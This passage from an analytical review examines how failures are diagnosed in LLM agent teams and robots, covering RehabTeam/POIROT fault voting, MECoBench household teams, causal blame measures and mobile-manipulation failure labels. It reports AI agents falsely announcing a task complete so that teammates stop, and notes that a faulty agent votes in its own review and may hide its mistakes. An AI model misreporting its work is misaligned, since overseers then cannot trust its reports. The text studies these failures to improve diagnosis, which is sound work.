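| Chief | Robot, Doctor | 3 | 0.536 |
| Physiotherapist | Robot, Doctor | 3 | 0.536 |

The robot scores 0.607 + 0.536 + 0.536 = 1.68, and the Doctor scores 0.536 + 0.536 = 1.07. POIROT then marks the $k$ places with the highest scores, where $k$ is the number of faults the researchers planted. Here $k$ is 1, so it correctly marks the robot. But two of the three votes were wrong, and a simple majority rule would have marked both the robot and the Doctor and scored zero.

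The researchers compared POIROT with a single LLM evaluator that took no part in the session. The evaluator reads the full log and answers in one call, like the all-at-once method of Zhang and colleagues.

### Accuracy by model and by fault

To find out which phases help, the researchers also had the agents vote at earlier points in the procedure. The table gives the percentage of the 150 trials in which each version found exactly the right set of faults.

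| Procedure | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single evaluator | 17.3 | 32.0 | 12.7 |
| Agents vote straight from the log | 32.0 | 40.7 | 29.3 |
| Agents assess the session separately, then vote | 63.3 | 46.7 | 30.7 |
| Agents also read one another's assessments | 58.0 | 44.7 | 32.0 |
| Agents also question one another (full POIROT) | 42.0 | 29.3 | 18.7 |

Full POIROT beat the evaluator clearly with DeepSeek and narrowly with GPT-OSS 20B, but did not beat it with GPT-OSS 120B. The version without sharing or questioning beat the evaluator with all three models, and Dellibarda Varela and colleagues now recommend that version. They also found that the vote weights made no difference, since counting the votes equally gave the same answer in every trial. In an earlier version of their paper, where they called the team CORTEX, they had attributed POIROT's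 advantage to both the questioning and the weights.

Adding up the three models' results for each fault shows where the recommended version gained.

| Planted fault | Single evaluator | Separate assessments, then vote | Full POIROT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Chief | 17 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Physiotherapist | 1 of 30 | 11 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| Robot sensor | 28 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
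| Parent | 14 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Two faults | 33 of 270 | 103 of 270 | 57 of 270 |
| All five faults | 0 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

When one of the agents was at fault, the recommended version was correct in 61 of 90 trials and the evaluator in 18. When the robot or the parent was at fault, the recommended version was correct in 43 of 60 trials and the evaluator in 42. RehabTeam suggests that agents can be better than an outsider at finding one another's mistakes, but it provides no evidence that they are better at finding a hardware fault or a human one. Results also differed greatly between models. The recommended version identified the parent in all ten trials with DeepSeek and in none with GPT-OSS 20B.

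The Physiotherapist's fault may have been hard to find because three of the five faults have a similar effect. The Chief, the Physiotherapist and the parent all push for more therapy than the child should have, so someone who sees an excessive schedule in the log still has to work out which of them introduced it.

Accuracy fell sharply when there was more than one fault. The recommended version identified 69% of the single faults but 38% of the pairs. Its four correct answers for the five-fault scenario all came from DeepSeek. When the faults were in the Physiotherapist and the sensor, only one of 150 attempts across the five procedures and three models was correct. The evaluator sometimes did much better than the agents. With GPT-OSS 120B, it identified the faults in both the sensor and the parent in all ten trials, while the recommended version did so in four.

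These combined cases matter especially for robots, because an accident like the dropped box may result from several faults. An investigation that found only one would leave the others unrepaired.

### Why discussion didn't help

Separate self-assessment helped DeepSeek most, almost doubling its accuracy compared with voting straight from the log. GPT-OSS 120B gained six percentage points, and GPT-OSS 20B got two more of the 150 trials right. The evidence for self-assessment on RehabTeam therefore comes largely from DeepSeek.

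Letting the agents read one another's assessments changed accuracy little but made them agree more. With DeepSeek, all three agents voted the same way in 69% of trials, and the team's answer was right in 58%. With GPT-OSS 20B, they were unanimous in 79% of trials and right in 32%, although much of that agreement was on blaming nobody. A clinic that treated a unanimous vote as confirmation would often be wrong.

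The questioning phase lowered accuracy the most on RehabTeam, by 13 to 16 points with each model. It made the agents less unanimous without making their votes more accurate. With DeepSeek, the average number of components in a vote that were not at fault roughly doubled, as the agents heard more suspicions and added them to their votes.

In the 12-agent trading team, sharing the assessments caused the damage. Accuracy fell from 85.3% to 36.3% with DeepSeek and from 83.3% to 34.3% with GPT-OSS 120B. After reading the summary, the DeepSeek team blamed the agent that analyses company accounts for four faults that lay elsewhere, each in at least 16 of 17 trials.

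Most agents kept the component they suspected and added the one that others had named, as happened in 82% of the GPT-OSS 120B votes. Nearly all of them added the same working component, so it received at least as many votes as the faulty one. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues compare this to an informational cascade, in which people copy earlier choices instead of relying on what they know themselves. Unlike people in a cascade, the agents also kept their own view, so the conformity was hard to see in any single vote.

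The market data also contained unplanned oddities that the researchers chose to leave in, which may have given the agents a shared false lead. RehabTeam may have suffered less from sharing because it has only three agents, or because no similar oddity stands out in its sessions. The researchers suggest removing the summary's list of components that several agents suspect. If the agents then stopped converging, the list would be the main problem, and sharing some information might still be useful.

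### Who knew the number of faults?

POIROT's final answer uses $k$, the true number of faulty components. In the prompt printed in the paper, which refers to a trading session, the evaluator must name the component or components that originated the fault without being given $k$. If the RehabTeam prompt was otherwise the same, the evaluator had to infer how many components to blame.

Knowing $k$ is a substantial advantage because it leaves only seven possible answers for a single fault and 21 for two or five faults. A random guess would then be right in about 8% of RehabTeam trials, compared with 0.8% if all 128 answers were possible. DeepSeek's 63.3% is far above 8%, so knowing $k$ cannot explain all of it.

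The agents' individual votes are a better guide because they don't use $k$. After self-assessment, each DeepSeek agent's vote was exactly right in 30% to 34% of trials, compared with 17.3% for the evaluator. The GPT-OSS agents did worse than the evaluator, with 7% to 13% exactly right against 32% for the 120B model, and 2% to 8% against 12.7% for the 20B model. Some of this shortfall comes from agents that blamed nobody, an option that POIROT explicitly offers and the evaluator's prompt does not. Even so, with both GPT-OSS models, the team beat the evaluator only after the formula pooled the votes and cut the result to the right number of components.

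The same problem affects the researchers' finding that the team's answer is more accurate than its best agent's. In the invented votes above, the Chief wrongly blamed the Doctor as well as the robot, while the team's answer was right because the formula discarded the Doctor. This correction counts in the team's favor, but it came from knowing $k$, which nobody would know after a real accident. The ablation is more reliable, since every version in which the agents vote uses the same $k$.

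The comparison is also unequal because, in the recommended version, each of the three agents processes its log twice, which uses about five to seven times as many tokens as the evaluator's single call. A stricter test would run the evaluator six times, pool its answers in the same way, and also give it $k$.

The number of trials also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The researchers report that the recommended version's lead on RehabTeam is statistically significant for all three models. But the ten trials of each scenario repeat the same scripted fault, and the system often finds that fault in all ten or in none. With DeepSeek, for example, the recommended version found four of the five single faults in every trial and the Doctor's fault in three of ten. The statistics are therefore much better evidence about these 15 scenarios than about unscripted faults.

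### How much of the robot was tested

The experiment used none of the robot's hardware. The patient data are synthetic, and Dellibarda Varela and colleagues report no session with a child or a moving robot. All five faults concern an assessment or a therapy plan, so the experiment does not include slipping cables, late commands or actions that overlap in time.

The sensor fault is also unlike anything the robot's sensors would normally produce. *Cable-Driven Exoskeleton for Ankle Rehabilitation in Children with Cerebral Palsy* lists a motion sensor at the pelvis, encoders that measure cable length, and load cells that measure how much weight the robot supports. None of these measures pain or proprioception. Normally, patients report their own pain and a clinician scores their proprioception, so the planted fault is a false clinical score that the researchers labelled as a hardware fault.

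A more realistic fault would be a load cell that reads too high, so that the robot supports less of the child's weight than the plan requires. The readings would be slightly wrong, perhaps with no clinical note to contradict them. The success rate of 28 out of 30 for the sensor fault shows that language models can notice when two statements conflict, but it is weak evidence that they could find a bad load cell. The hardware was also at an early stage in 2025, when the article's new ankle module had been tested on a healthy person but not yet on patients.

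Fault injection makes BLAME's labels more certain than the expert labels in Who&When. But the labels record only where each error was, not what effect it had. When both the Doctor and the sensor misreport the child's pain, one error might have been enough to produce the wrong plan. BLAME still requires a diagnosis to name both, whether or not correcting just one would have prevented the failure. An agent might also make a mistake that nobody planted, and BLAME would mark a diagnosis wrong for correctly including it.

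Every session also contains a fault, and the prompt tells the agents at the start that something has gone wrong. We therefore can't tell from the results how often POIROT would blame an agent, parent or robot after a normal session. A clinic would need that figure, because a false alarm could interrupt a child's treatment or lead staff to distrust an innocent parent.

The researchers acknowledge that they have not compared POIROT's answers with those of human experts. They also note that POIROT works only after a session ends, whereas in a clinic the diagnosis should come before the fault reaches the patient.

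### Should agents judge failures they may have caused?

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues give several reasons for letting the agents judge. Each agent already has the instructions and knowledge for its role, so nobody needs to design a separate medical evaluator. Each reads only its own part of the record, so it is less likely to miss a detail in a long log. The result also does not depend on a single judge. The team's largest gain over the evaluator was for faulty agents, which fits this argument.

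The faulty agent also votes, and POIROT has no way to exclude it. In a team of three, one bad vote has a large influence on the result. Some of the planted faults come with persuasive arguments, but none involves an agent that tries to mislead the review afterwards, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents that hide their mistakes.

A more basic problem is that all the agents in a run use the same language model. They have different instructions and see different parts of the log, but they share whatever errors the model acquired in training. If the Doctor misreads a pain scale because of such an error, the Chief and the Physiotherapist will probably accept the misreading. A scripted fault doesn't test this, because it makes one agent depart from what the model would otherwise do, and the others can notice. An evaluator built on the same model has the same weakness, though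 one built on a different model might not.

Reviewing their own work did not always help the agents find the fault. With DeepSeek, the team identified the Doctor's fault in seven of ten trials when voting straight from the log, in three after self-assessment, and in none after reading one another's reports. With GPT-OSS 20B, it did so in three trials from the log, ten after self-assessment, and ten after reading the reports. These totals don't show whether the Doctor defended itself or its colleagues overlooked the error.

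A more cautious arrangement would have each agent write its report separately and leave the decision to a clinician or an evaluator built on a different model. The experiments show how much the reports add when the agents vote, but the evaluator never received them. It might do as well as the agents' vote if it had the three reports, and this would be easy to test.

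## Simulated household robot teams: failures caused jointly

RehabTeam's agents exchanged text, and every planted fault had a known source. Robots that share a kitchen can also fail because of how their actions combine, even when each action would be harmless alone. Simulated homes are useful for studying these failures because several agents act at the same time and a failed run does no physical damage.

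*MECoBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 96 household tasks set in VirtualHome, a simulator of furnished homes. Each task asks the agents to put two to seven objects in their places, such as plates in the dishwasher. Every task has a parallel and a sequential version, which makes 192 test cases. In the parallel version, every agent can enter every room. In the sequential version, each agent can enter only its own rooms, so the agents must hand objects to one another, which works only if they stand within two metres of each other.

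At each step, an agent receives images of its surroundings, may send a message, and chooses one action, such as walking to a table or grabbing a cup. The researchers tested 15 models that accept images, from GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro down to open models small enough to run locally. They compared several ways of communicating:

- Under broadcast, each agent can send one message to all the others before acting.
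- In a discussion, the agents speak in turn and can add further rounds until they agree.
- With a leader, the others report to one agent, which assigns the next action to each.
- In isolated mode, the agents exchange nothing.

Parallel teams had one to five agents and sequential teams had two. A parallel team had 60 steps in total, so each agent in a pair had 30 and each agent in a team of five had 12. With the open model Qwen3-VL-32B, success rose from 58% for one agent to 80% for two and 84% for four, then fell to 74% for five. Messages mattered most when agents had to hand things over. On sequential tasks, the success of Gemma4-31B, another open model, fell from 82% to 18% when agents could not send messages.

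### What goes wrong

Liu, Zhang and colleagues measured two kinds of failure in the broadcast runs, combining all models and team sizes.

| Behaviour | Tasks | Share of runs | Lift | Success rate with it | Difference from runs without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents grab the same object | Parallel | 22.9% | 1.5 | 71.4% | −9.0 points |
| Team wrongly believes it has finished | Parallel | 1.0% | No finite value | 0% | −73.7 points |
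| Team wrongly believes it has finished | Sequential | 1.5% | No finite value | 0% | −40.9 points |

When two agents try to grab the same object at the same step, the simulator gives it to one of them at random. The other stands idle, losing that action and any it used to get there. The 22.9% is not a collision rate, and real robots reaching for the same glass could do far more damage.

The second failure starts when one agent falsely announces that the task is complete. The others believe it, and the whole team waits until the steps run out. Each agent's prompt includes the task's current progress, so the others could have checked the claim. The failure requires both the false announcement and teammates that accept it. If the researchers applied the label only to runs in which the whole team stopped, the success rate of those runs is zero by definition.

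False beliefs about objects spread in the same way. In one run, an agent said it would fetch a wineglass but picked up a bowl and put it on the kitchen table. Two teammates crossed the wineglass off their lists, and no agent looked for it again.

Swain, Han and colleagues (2026), in *VirtualEnv*, a simulator with both indoor and outdoor scenes, sorted the failures of their agents into six kinds:

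| Failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Searching the same rooms repeatedly | 30.4% |
| Pursuing an object that does not exist | 18.5% |
| Assuming the wrong state of an object | 15.2% |
| Poor coordination between agents | 14.1% |
| Planning physically impossible actions | 12.0% |
| Confusing similar-looking objects | 9.8% |

The percentages are consistent with a total of 92 failures, 13 of them in coordination. They add up to 100%, so Swain and colleagues apparently put each failure in only one category. The wineglass run would fit at least two, because one agent confused two objects and the others failed to check. The paper does not explain how the category was chosen. Allowing only one label per failure will undercount coordination problems if the labeller tends to pick the first mistake.

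### What lift shows

Lift is the share of failed runs that contain a behaviour, divided by the share of successful runs that contain it. A lift of 1 means the behaviour is equally common in both. No successful run contained a false completion, so calculating its lift would mean dividing by zero.

The reported rates for grab conflicts would produce roughly these counts in 1,000 parallel runs:

| | Failed | Succeeded | Total |
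|---|---|---|---|
| With a conflict | 65 | 164 | 229 |
| Without a conflict | 151 | 620 | 771 |
| Total | 216 | 784 | 1,000 |

About 30% of failed runs contain a conflict, compared with 21% of successful ones. These percentages give a ratio of just over 1.4. The paper reports 1.5, presumably from unrounded counts. Even if conflicts caused the entire nine-point difference in success rate between runs with and without them, eliminating conflicts would prevent only about 21 failures per 1,000 runs.

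Conflicts may have caused even fewer failures than that, because a larger team has more conflicts but also fewer steps per agent. Qwen3-VL-32B teams of five had duplicate grabs in 57.4% of runs, and the researchers use this to explain why success fell with the fifth agent. But adding that agent also cut each agent's allowance from 15 steps to 12, which could have lowered success without any conflicts.

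Another result in the paper shows that a raw comparison can mislead. Among parallel runs in which an agent grabbed a wrong object, teams that corrected themselves or one another succeeded in 61.1% of runs, compared with 66.2% for teams that did not. But the teams that corrected mistakes had also made more of them, averaging 3.8 wrong grabs per run compared with 2.8. When the researchers compared runs with similar numbers of wrong grabs, those with corrections had a success rate 2.4 percentage points higher. This adjustment is imperfect, because a correction can prevent later wrong grabs and so change the number used to match the runs. The researchers report no such adjustment for grab conflicts.

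Varying the number of conflicts and measuring success would give better evidence, and the comparison of protocols nearly does this. For pairs of Gemma4-31B agents, moving from broadcast to discussion cut conflicting actions from 1.9% to 0.1%. Success went from 83% to 80%, a difference of three tasks out of 96. Removing nearly all the conflicts brought no visible benefit, but this doesn't prove that conflicts are harmless, because discussion changes other things too.

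Yu and colleagues report a similar pattern. They compared DynaHMRC, in which each robot has its own LLM, with COHERENT, an earlier system in which one central LLM directs every robot. With four types of robot and GPT-4o, DynaHMRC averaged more conflicting actions than COHERENT (1.44 versus 0.96) but succeeded in more runs (86% versus 56%).

An investigator could test whether a conflict caused a particular failure by using counterfactual replay, which means restarting the simulator many times just before the conflict and sending one agent to a different object.

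### The missing fork

Yu and colleagues describe in detail a failed COHERENT run in which three robots had 30 steps to put a book, a fork and some soap in a tray. The robots were Bob, a fixed arm; Alice, a mobile robot with an arm; and Lucy, a drone.

| Step | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 | The central model's progress list contains the book and some toothpaste, which was not part of the task |
| 19–26 | The list contains the book, toothpaste and soap; the central model orders the robots to wait or declares the task complete |
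| 27 | The central model orders Bob to pick up the fork; Bob's map of its surroundings contains no fork |
| 28–29 | Alice searches a table and finds nothing; obstacles block Lucy |
| 30 | The run ends with the book, soap and toothpaste in the tray |

Who&When defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run, which points to the toothpaste. Had the central model noticed that error at step 9, the team would have had 21 steps left to look for the fork. But the first order to wait, around step 19, also qualifies if a team that made no further mistakes could have found and delivered the fork in 11 steps. It is doubtful that this team would have done so, given how its search went at the end. The robots never located the fork, so the question can't be settled from the log.

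Identifying the faulty step also doesn't make clear how the mistake happened. The toothpaste was in the tray at the end, so the progress list may have accurately recorded the tray's contents. The mistake would then have been to assume that the three objects in the tray were the three requested. A few lines of ordinary code comparing the list with the request would catch this, whichever step an investigator blames.

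Yu and colleagues conclude that no single low-level action caused the failure. They attribute it to a false belief in the central model, which spread to every robot, and argue that a decentralised team is less vulnerable to this. One selected run from a rival system is weak support for that argument. The MECoBench teams that stopped too early were using broadcast, which is leaderless, so a false belief can also spread through a team without a leader.

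A feature of the design can contribute to a failure without appearing as a step in the log. DynaHMRC's robots keep only the last ten steps of their history by default, so a robot may lose an important message and then act sensibly on what it still remembers. Yu and colleagues tested the value of this history by removing it from the version that uses Qwen3-4B, a small open model they had trained for these tasks. The success rate fell from 80% to 69% when the goal changed during the run, but only from 85% to 83% when nothing changed. This test is better causal evidence than a lift because the researchers changed the component themselves, but it measures an average effect and cannot show whether a lost message caused a particular run to fail.

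### When no single step is decisive

Suppose two robots meet at a doorway and each waits for the other until time runs out. If either had gone first, both would have got through, so both decisions to wait were decisive. They happened at the same moment, so a rule that blames the earliest decisive error can't distinguish between them. If the log lists Robot A first, a program applying the rule will blame Robot A only because of that order.

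The team had no way to decide which robot should go first. Neither robot's wait was a mistake in itself, and making both go instead would be worse, since they would collide in the doorway.

In a second invented case, Robot C is standing in a doorway with a tray of glasses. Robots A and B drive towards it from opposite sides without checking that the doorway is clear, and they hit it at the same instant. Either impact alone would have knocked over the tray, so correcting only one robot's fault would not have saved the run. As with the box that two robots gripped too weakly, there is no decisive error. But here each fault was enough to cause the failure by itself, which makes the failure overdetermined.

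### Two ways to handle joint causes

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed an account of actual causation that can deal with such cases. It starts from a model, a list of variables with equations that connect them. Suppose that this household also lacked a reservation rule, under which a robot must reserve a doorway before entering it. Robot C would have held the reservation, and the control software would have stopped both of the others. Let $R = 1$ if the rule is missing, $A = 1$ if Robot A fails to check the doorway, and $B = 1$ if Robot B fails to check. The collision $F$ is then

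$$F = R \land (A \lor B),$$

where $\land$ means "and" and $\lor$ means "or". In the accident, all three variables equal 1.

In the version of the account that Halpern published in 2015, a set of facts is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The facts and the outcome both occurred.
2. Changing those facts, while holding some or none of the other variables at their actual values, would have prevented the outcome.
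3. No smaller part of the set meets the second condition.

The missing rule is a cause on its own, because setting $R$ to 0 prevents the collision. Setting only $A$ or only $B$ to 0 does not prevent it, but setting both to 0 does, so the two failures to check together form a cause, and each is part of it.

Halpern and Pearl's earlier version also lets an investigator test a fact under circumstances that did not occur. If Robot B had checked, Robot A's failure would have decided the outcome, so that failure counts as a cause by itself. Hana Chockler and Halpern used this idea to define a degree of responsibility, $1/(1+k)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the fact. The missing rule scores 1 because it needs no other changes, and each robot's failure scores 1/2 because it needs one.

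The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised to divide the winnings of a group among its members, produces shares that add up to the whole. Applied to an accident, it starts with every fault corrected and brings the faults back one at a time. The fault whose return triggers the collision receives the blame for that order. Its share is the average over all $n!$ possible orders of the $n$ faults:

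$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\bigl[v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\bigr].$$

Here $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of faults that come before fault $i$ in the order $\pi$, and $v$ equals 1 if a set of faults is enough to cause the collision and 0 if it is not. Three faults have six orders:

| Order | Fault that triggers the collision |
|---|---|
| Rule, A, B | A |
| Rule, B, A | B |
| A, rule, B | Rule |
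| B, rule, A | Rule |
| A, B, rule | Rule |
| B, A, rule | Rule |

The missing rule triggers the collision in four of the six orders, and each robot triggers it in one.

| Fault | Decisive if corrected alone? | Actual cause (2015 version) | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing reservation rule | Yes | Yes | 1 | 2/3 |
| Robot A's failure to check | No | Only together with B's | 1/2 | 1/6 |
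| Robot B's failure to check | No | Only together with A's | 1/2 | 1/6 |

### Can a share of blame guide a repair?

These numbers depend on what the investigator puts in the model. If the investigator leaves out the missing reservation rule, each robot's Shapley share becomes 1/2. If the investigator instead keeps that rule and adds a missing speed limit that would also have prevented the collision on its own, the rule's share falls from 2/3 to 5/12, the speed limit receives 5/12, and each robot's share falls to 1/12, even though the accident is the same. A robot supplier could therefore reduce its apparent share of the blame by listing more safeguards that the household might have had.

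The calculation also requires the outcome of every combination of faults. Three faults have eight combinations, so running each one 50 times would take 400 runs, which is feasible in a simulator. Ten faults have 1,024 combinations. After a real collision, investigators could test at most a few combinations.

A large share does not identify the best repair either. If a robot breaks down while it holds a reservation, the reservation rule could close a doorway indefinitely. Better obstacle detection on both robots might cost more but also prevent collisions in corridors and around people. Choosing between these repairs requires knowing their costs and side effects, which the calculation does not include.

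These methods direct attention to the coordination rule, which is neither an agent nor a step. That is a real advantage, but most of it comes from including the rule among the possible causes. Once the rule is included, the simpler test of correcting one thing at a time also finds it. The more elaborate methods are useful mainly because they still identify both robots as contributing to the failure. An operator who relied on the simple test might add the reservation rule and leave two robots that still drive into doorways without looking.

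An operator can also test a coordination rule without first deciding which robot was to blame. In MECoBench, changing the rule for who decides from broadcast to a leader cut the handover failure rate of Gemma4-31B pairs from 32% to 14% on the same tasks. With Qwen3-VL-32B, the same change raised the rate from 29% to 38%, so an operator who replaced the model would have to repeat the test before relying on the same rule.

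## Mobile manipulation robots: separating bad plans from bad execution

The household teams failed partly because of how several robots' actions combined. A single robot can be just as hard to diagnose if it has to both drive around a room and use its arm, which roboticists call mobile manipulation. If it fails to fetch a cup, its planner may have sent it to the wrong cupboard, it may have parked too far from the shelf, or its fingers may have missed the handle.

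*Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated kitchen robot. A language model, Kimi K3, plans the task and gives one short instruction at a time to a vision-language-action model, which drives the robot and handles objects. The vision-language-action model has an 80% success rate on single skills, but the whole system succeeded in only 19 of 100 runs on 20 tasks that each combine 2 to 15 subtasks.

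Some of that drop is expected because a task succeeds only if all its subtasks do. If every subtask succeeded independently with probability 0.8, a task with $H$ subtasks would succeed with probability $0.8^H$, and the average success rate over the 20 tasks would be 41%. The robot did much worse than that even though its planner could retry failed steps, so combining the skills probably caused additional failures.

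### The earliest error left unresolved

Wang and colleagues used the video, the planner's history, the robot's readings and the simulator's record of every object's position to find where each of the 81 failed runs went wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, diagnosed each run three times. Human reviewers then checked its suggestions against the record and labeled each run with one primary failure.

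The primary failure is the earliest error that the robot never corrected and that kept it from finishing the task. If the robot misses a cup, never picks it up and later makes the placing motion with an empty gripper, reviewers label the failure as grasping. If it picks up the cup on the second try and then puts it down in the wrong spot, they label it as placement. Reviewers look for a recovery in the planner's next three attempts, then in the rest of the run.

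This rule is easier to apply than the decisive error in Who&When, because reviewers only have to establish what the robot did, not what would have happened after a correction. But an error can cause a failure even if the robot corrects it. For example, a robot might drop a bowl, spend most of its remaining time retrieving it, and run out of time on the way to the table. The run would have succeeded without the drop, but the rule ignores the drop because the robot recovered.

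| Primary failure | Failed runs | Share | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task planning | 17 | 21.0% | Wrong target, or steps in the wrong order |
| Navigation and base positioning | 21 | 25.9% | Right counter, but the arm can't reach the object |
| Local manipulation | 43 | 53.1% | Empty grasp, or an object in the wrong place |

Three reviewers independently labelled a random 30 of the failed runs and agreed unanimously on 26. The paper gives a Fleiss' kappa of 0.86, a measure that corrects for agreement by chance. If the other four runs split the reviewers two to one, any two reviewers agreed 91.1% of the time. Given how common each label was, chance alone would produce about 37.6%, so

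$$\kappa = \frac{0.911 - 0.376}{1 - 0.376} \approx 0.86.$$

On another sample of 30, with 11 narrower labels, the reviewers were unanimous on 24 and kappa was 0.79. These are good results, but the reviewers had an exact record of every object's position, which nobody has for a real kitchen. The paper also doesn't state whether they had already seen GPT-5.6 Sol's suggestions for these runs. If they had, those suggestions may account for some of the agreement.

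### From labels to repairs

Wang and colleagues then made four additions to the system without changing the vision-language-action model. The table shows the success rate after each addition, how many failed runs the addition turned into successes, and how many of those runs had the kind of failure it was meant to fix.

| Addition | What it does | Success | Runs rescued | With the targeted failure |
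|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 19% | | |
| Skill library | Gives the planner a summary of a demonstration video | 25% | 8 | 5 |
| Visual memory | Lets the planner ask for earlier images, such as the last view of a basket | 29% | 7 | 4 |
| Base adjustment | Measures the distance to the target and moves the robot if it is over 0.75 m | 40% | 15 | 11 |
| Gripper adjustment | Shifts the gripper by up to 30 cm towards the target's measured position | 47% | 10 | 9 |

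Every version started from the same 100 initial states, so the comparison works much like counterfactual replay over many runs. In 29 of the 40 rescues, the repair matched the label. A repair based on a wrong diagnosis would probably have rescued few of the runs it targeted, so this is better evidence for the labels than the reviewers' agreement, which is possible even when the diagnosis is wrong.

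The evidence for the total gain is much stronger than the evidence for each separate addition. Each addition also turned two to four successes into failures, and only the gain from base adjustment is statistically significant on its own. With all the additions together, success rose from 18% to 49% on starting states that the researchers had not used during development. On five tasks from another simulated benchmark, BEHAVIOR-1K, it rose from 14% to 37% after the researchers retrained the movement model. A real two-armed robot succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, up from 5.

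Manipulation failures were the most common, but they were harder to repair than navigation or positioning failures. The full system succeeded in only 9 of the 43 runs that had originally failed in manipulation, compared with 12 of the 21 that had failed in navigation or positioning. A developer who went by the counts alone would have started with manipulation and fixed fewer runs.

The repairs also exposed other failures. Six of the original planning failures and six of the navigation failures became manipulation failures in the full system, because the robot now got far enough to try the grasp. A label that records only the earliest unresolved error can't show what would have gone wrong next, so developers have to repeat the diagnosis after each repair.

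Wang and colleagues conclude that developers can make robots more reliable by finding and repairing the current bottleneck "rather than uniformly scaling the underlying policy". Their results support repairing the bottleneck, but don't show that scaling works less well. Xiaomi Robotics 1, a single model trained on more than 100,000 hours of robot data, succeeded in 44% of the same runs and 45% of the new ones, almost matching the repaired system. The study also has no comparison group of engineers who made improvements without labelling failures, so it shows that diagnosis can guide a repair, but not that repair depends on it.

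### Why a failed grasp is harder to read than a bad plan

Errors in a written plan are easier to find than errors in a grasp. A reader can compare the plan with the request line by line and see whether a step is missing. A grasp depends on force, friction and positioning to within millimetres. The gripper often hides the point of contact from the camera, and the slip that causes the failure may happen between two images.

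*RoboBench* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) includes 296 multiple-choice questions about failures, some caused by planning errors, such as a wrong object or a missing step, and others by execution errors, such as a misaligned gripper, a path that overshoots or an early release. The best model reportedly scores about 81% on planning errors and 44% on execution errors, compared with about 81% and 47% for people. The gap between the model and people on execution errors means little, because each score would have a margin of error of nearly six points even if all 296 questions were about execution.

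The different origins of the two groups of questions probably also widen the gap. The researchers created the planning failures by altering correct plans, then checked by hand that each error was identifiable. The execution failures come from real robots, and experts labelled them. The researchers checked the whole benchmark for answerability, but they couldn't design the real errors to be visible.

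The low human score could have three causes. The images may lack the necessary evidence, since they contain no force readings. The answer choices may overlap, since "misaligned position" and "deviating trajectory" can describe the same missed grasp. Or people may be bad at this task. If each question has four options, someone who knew 29% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 47%.

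Missing evidence seems the most likely main cause. Wang and colleagues' reviewers also had to choose between similar labels, such as an unstable grasp and an object dropped in transit, but agreed unanimously in 80% of runs when they had the simulator's measurements. This comparison is loose because agreement isn't the same as accuracy and the failures were different. A direct test would be to give the same people the same RoboBench questions, first with force and position readings added and then with room for a free answer.

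### Failures that models do not notice

Asking a model why a grasp failed reveals that it failed, but a robot at work has to notice the failure itself. *FAER* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 vision-language models and four text-only models on a benchmark of 3,323 episodes of long household tasks, covering 65 tasks and 83 objects in three scenes. In one episode, a robot drops an object while cleaning a room. Nearly all the vision-language models, including GPT-4o, had a high false-negative rate, meaning that they often missed abnormal events.

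A missed event is worse than a wrong diagnosis in one respect, in that nobody investigates it. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its result is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. Newer models have been tested on related tasks, with other episodes. GPT-6 Astra, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Gemini 4 Argon controlled robots in the benchmark described next, and Qwen3.8-27B was asked to explain its own failed programs. Neither test gives a rate of missed events that can be compared with FAER's.

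### Fixed rules and an LLM judge

Software can detect some failures without a vision-language model, because a simulator records events such as a button press or a fall. *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Embodied Mind, Physical Action, and Mind-Action Composition* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses these records as the first layer of a diagnosis. Its benchmark, Mind2Act World, has 30 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Ten mainly test memory and reasoning, ten test precise or timely movement, and ten require both. The best system, GPT-6 Astra, had success rates of 52.7%, 39.0% and 12.0% on the three groups.

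Huang and colleagues diagnose a failed run by finding the first error from which the system could no longer recover and assigning it one of 21 codes. Fixed rules are used where the simulator's records are enough to decide the case. An LLM judge reviews the video and action history of the rest, and people decide the cases it marks as uncertain. Huang and colleagues applied this method to every failed run of three systems: G0.5, a vision-language-action model; InternW0, which also models how the scene will change; and GPT-6 Astra.

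| System | Failed runs | Settled by rules | Perception or reasoning errors, rules only | Perception or reasoning errors, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G0.5 | 8,470 | 38.1% | 44.9% | 27.7% |
| InternW0 | 8,220 | 33.6% | 53.0% | 32.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 589 | 22.2% | 27.5% | 30.4% |

The failures that rules can settle have a different mix of causes from the rest. For G0.5, the table implies that perception and reasoning account for 45% of the failures settled by rules but only 17% of the others. Huang and colleagues explain that it is easier to detect a misremembered item from the simulator's records than a motor fault from video. A developer who relied only on the rules would have worked on G0.5's memory first, although physical execution was its largest source of failure.

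Most of the diagnoses therefore depend on the judge, and the paper does not report how often the judge is wrong. If it were wrong 20% of the time, about 12% of G0.5's labels and 16% of GPT-6 Astra's would be wrong even if the rules never made a mistake. Fixed rules also work best in a simulator, which can log events such as which ingredient landed in the pot. A real kitchen has no such log, so rules would probably settle fewer cases there.

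The phrase "could no longer recover" is also doubtful for GPT-6 Astra. It chose to stop in 459 of its 589 failed runs, and in 264 of those it had used no more than 100 of its 150 permitted decisions. Some errors may count as unrecoverable only because the agent stopped trying. A developer could respond by improving the grasp or by requiring another attempt, and the code for the first error doesn't show which would help more. Huang and colleagues describe their labels as a classification, not a causal test.

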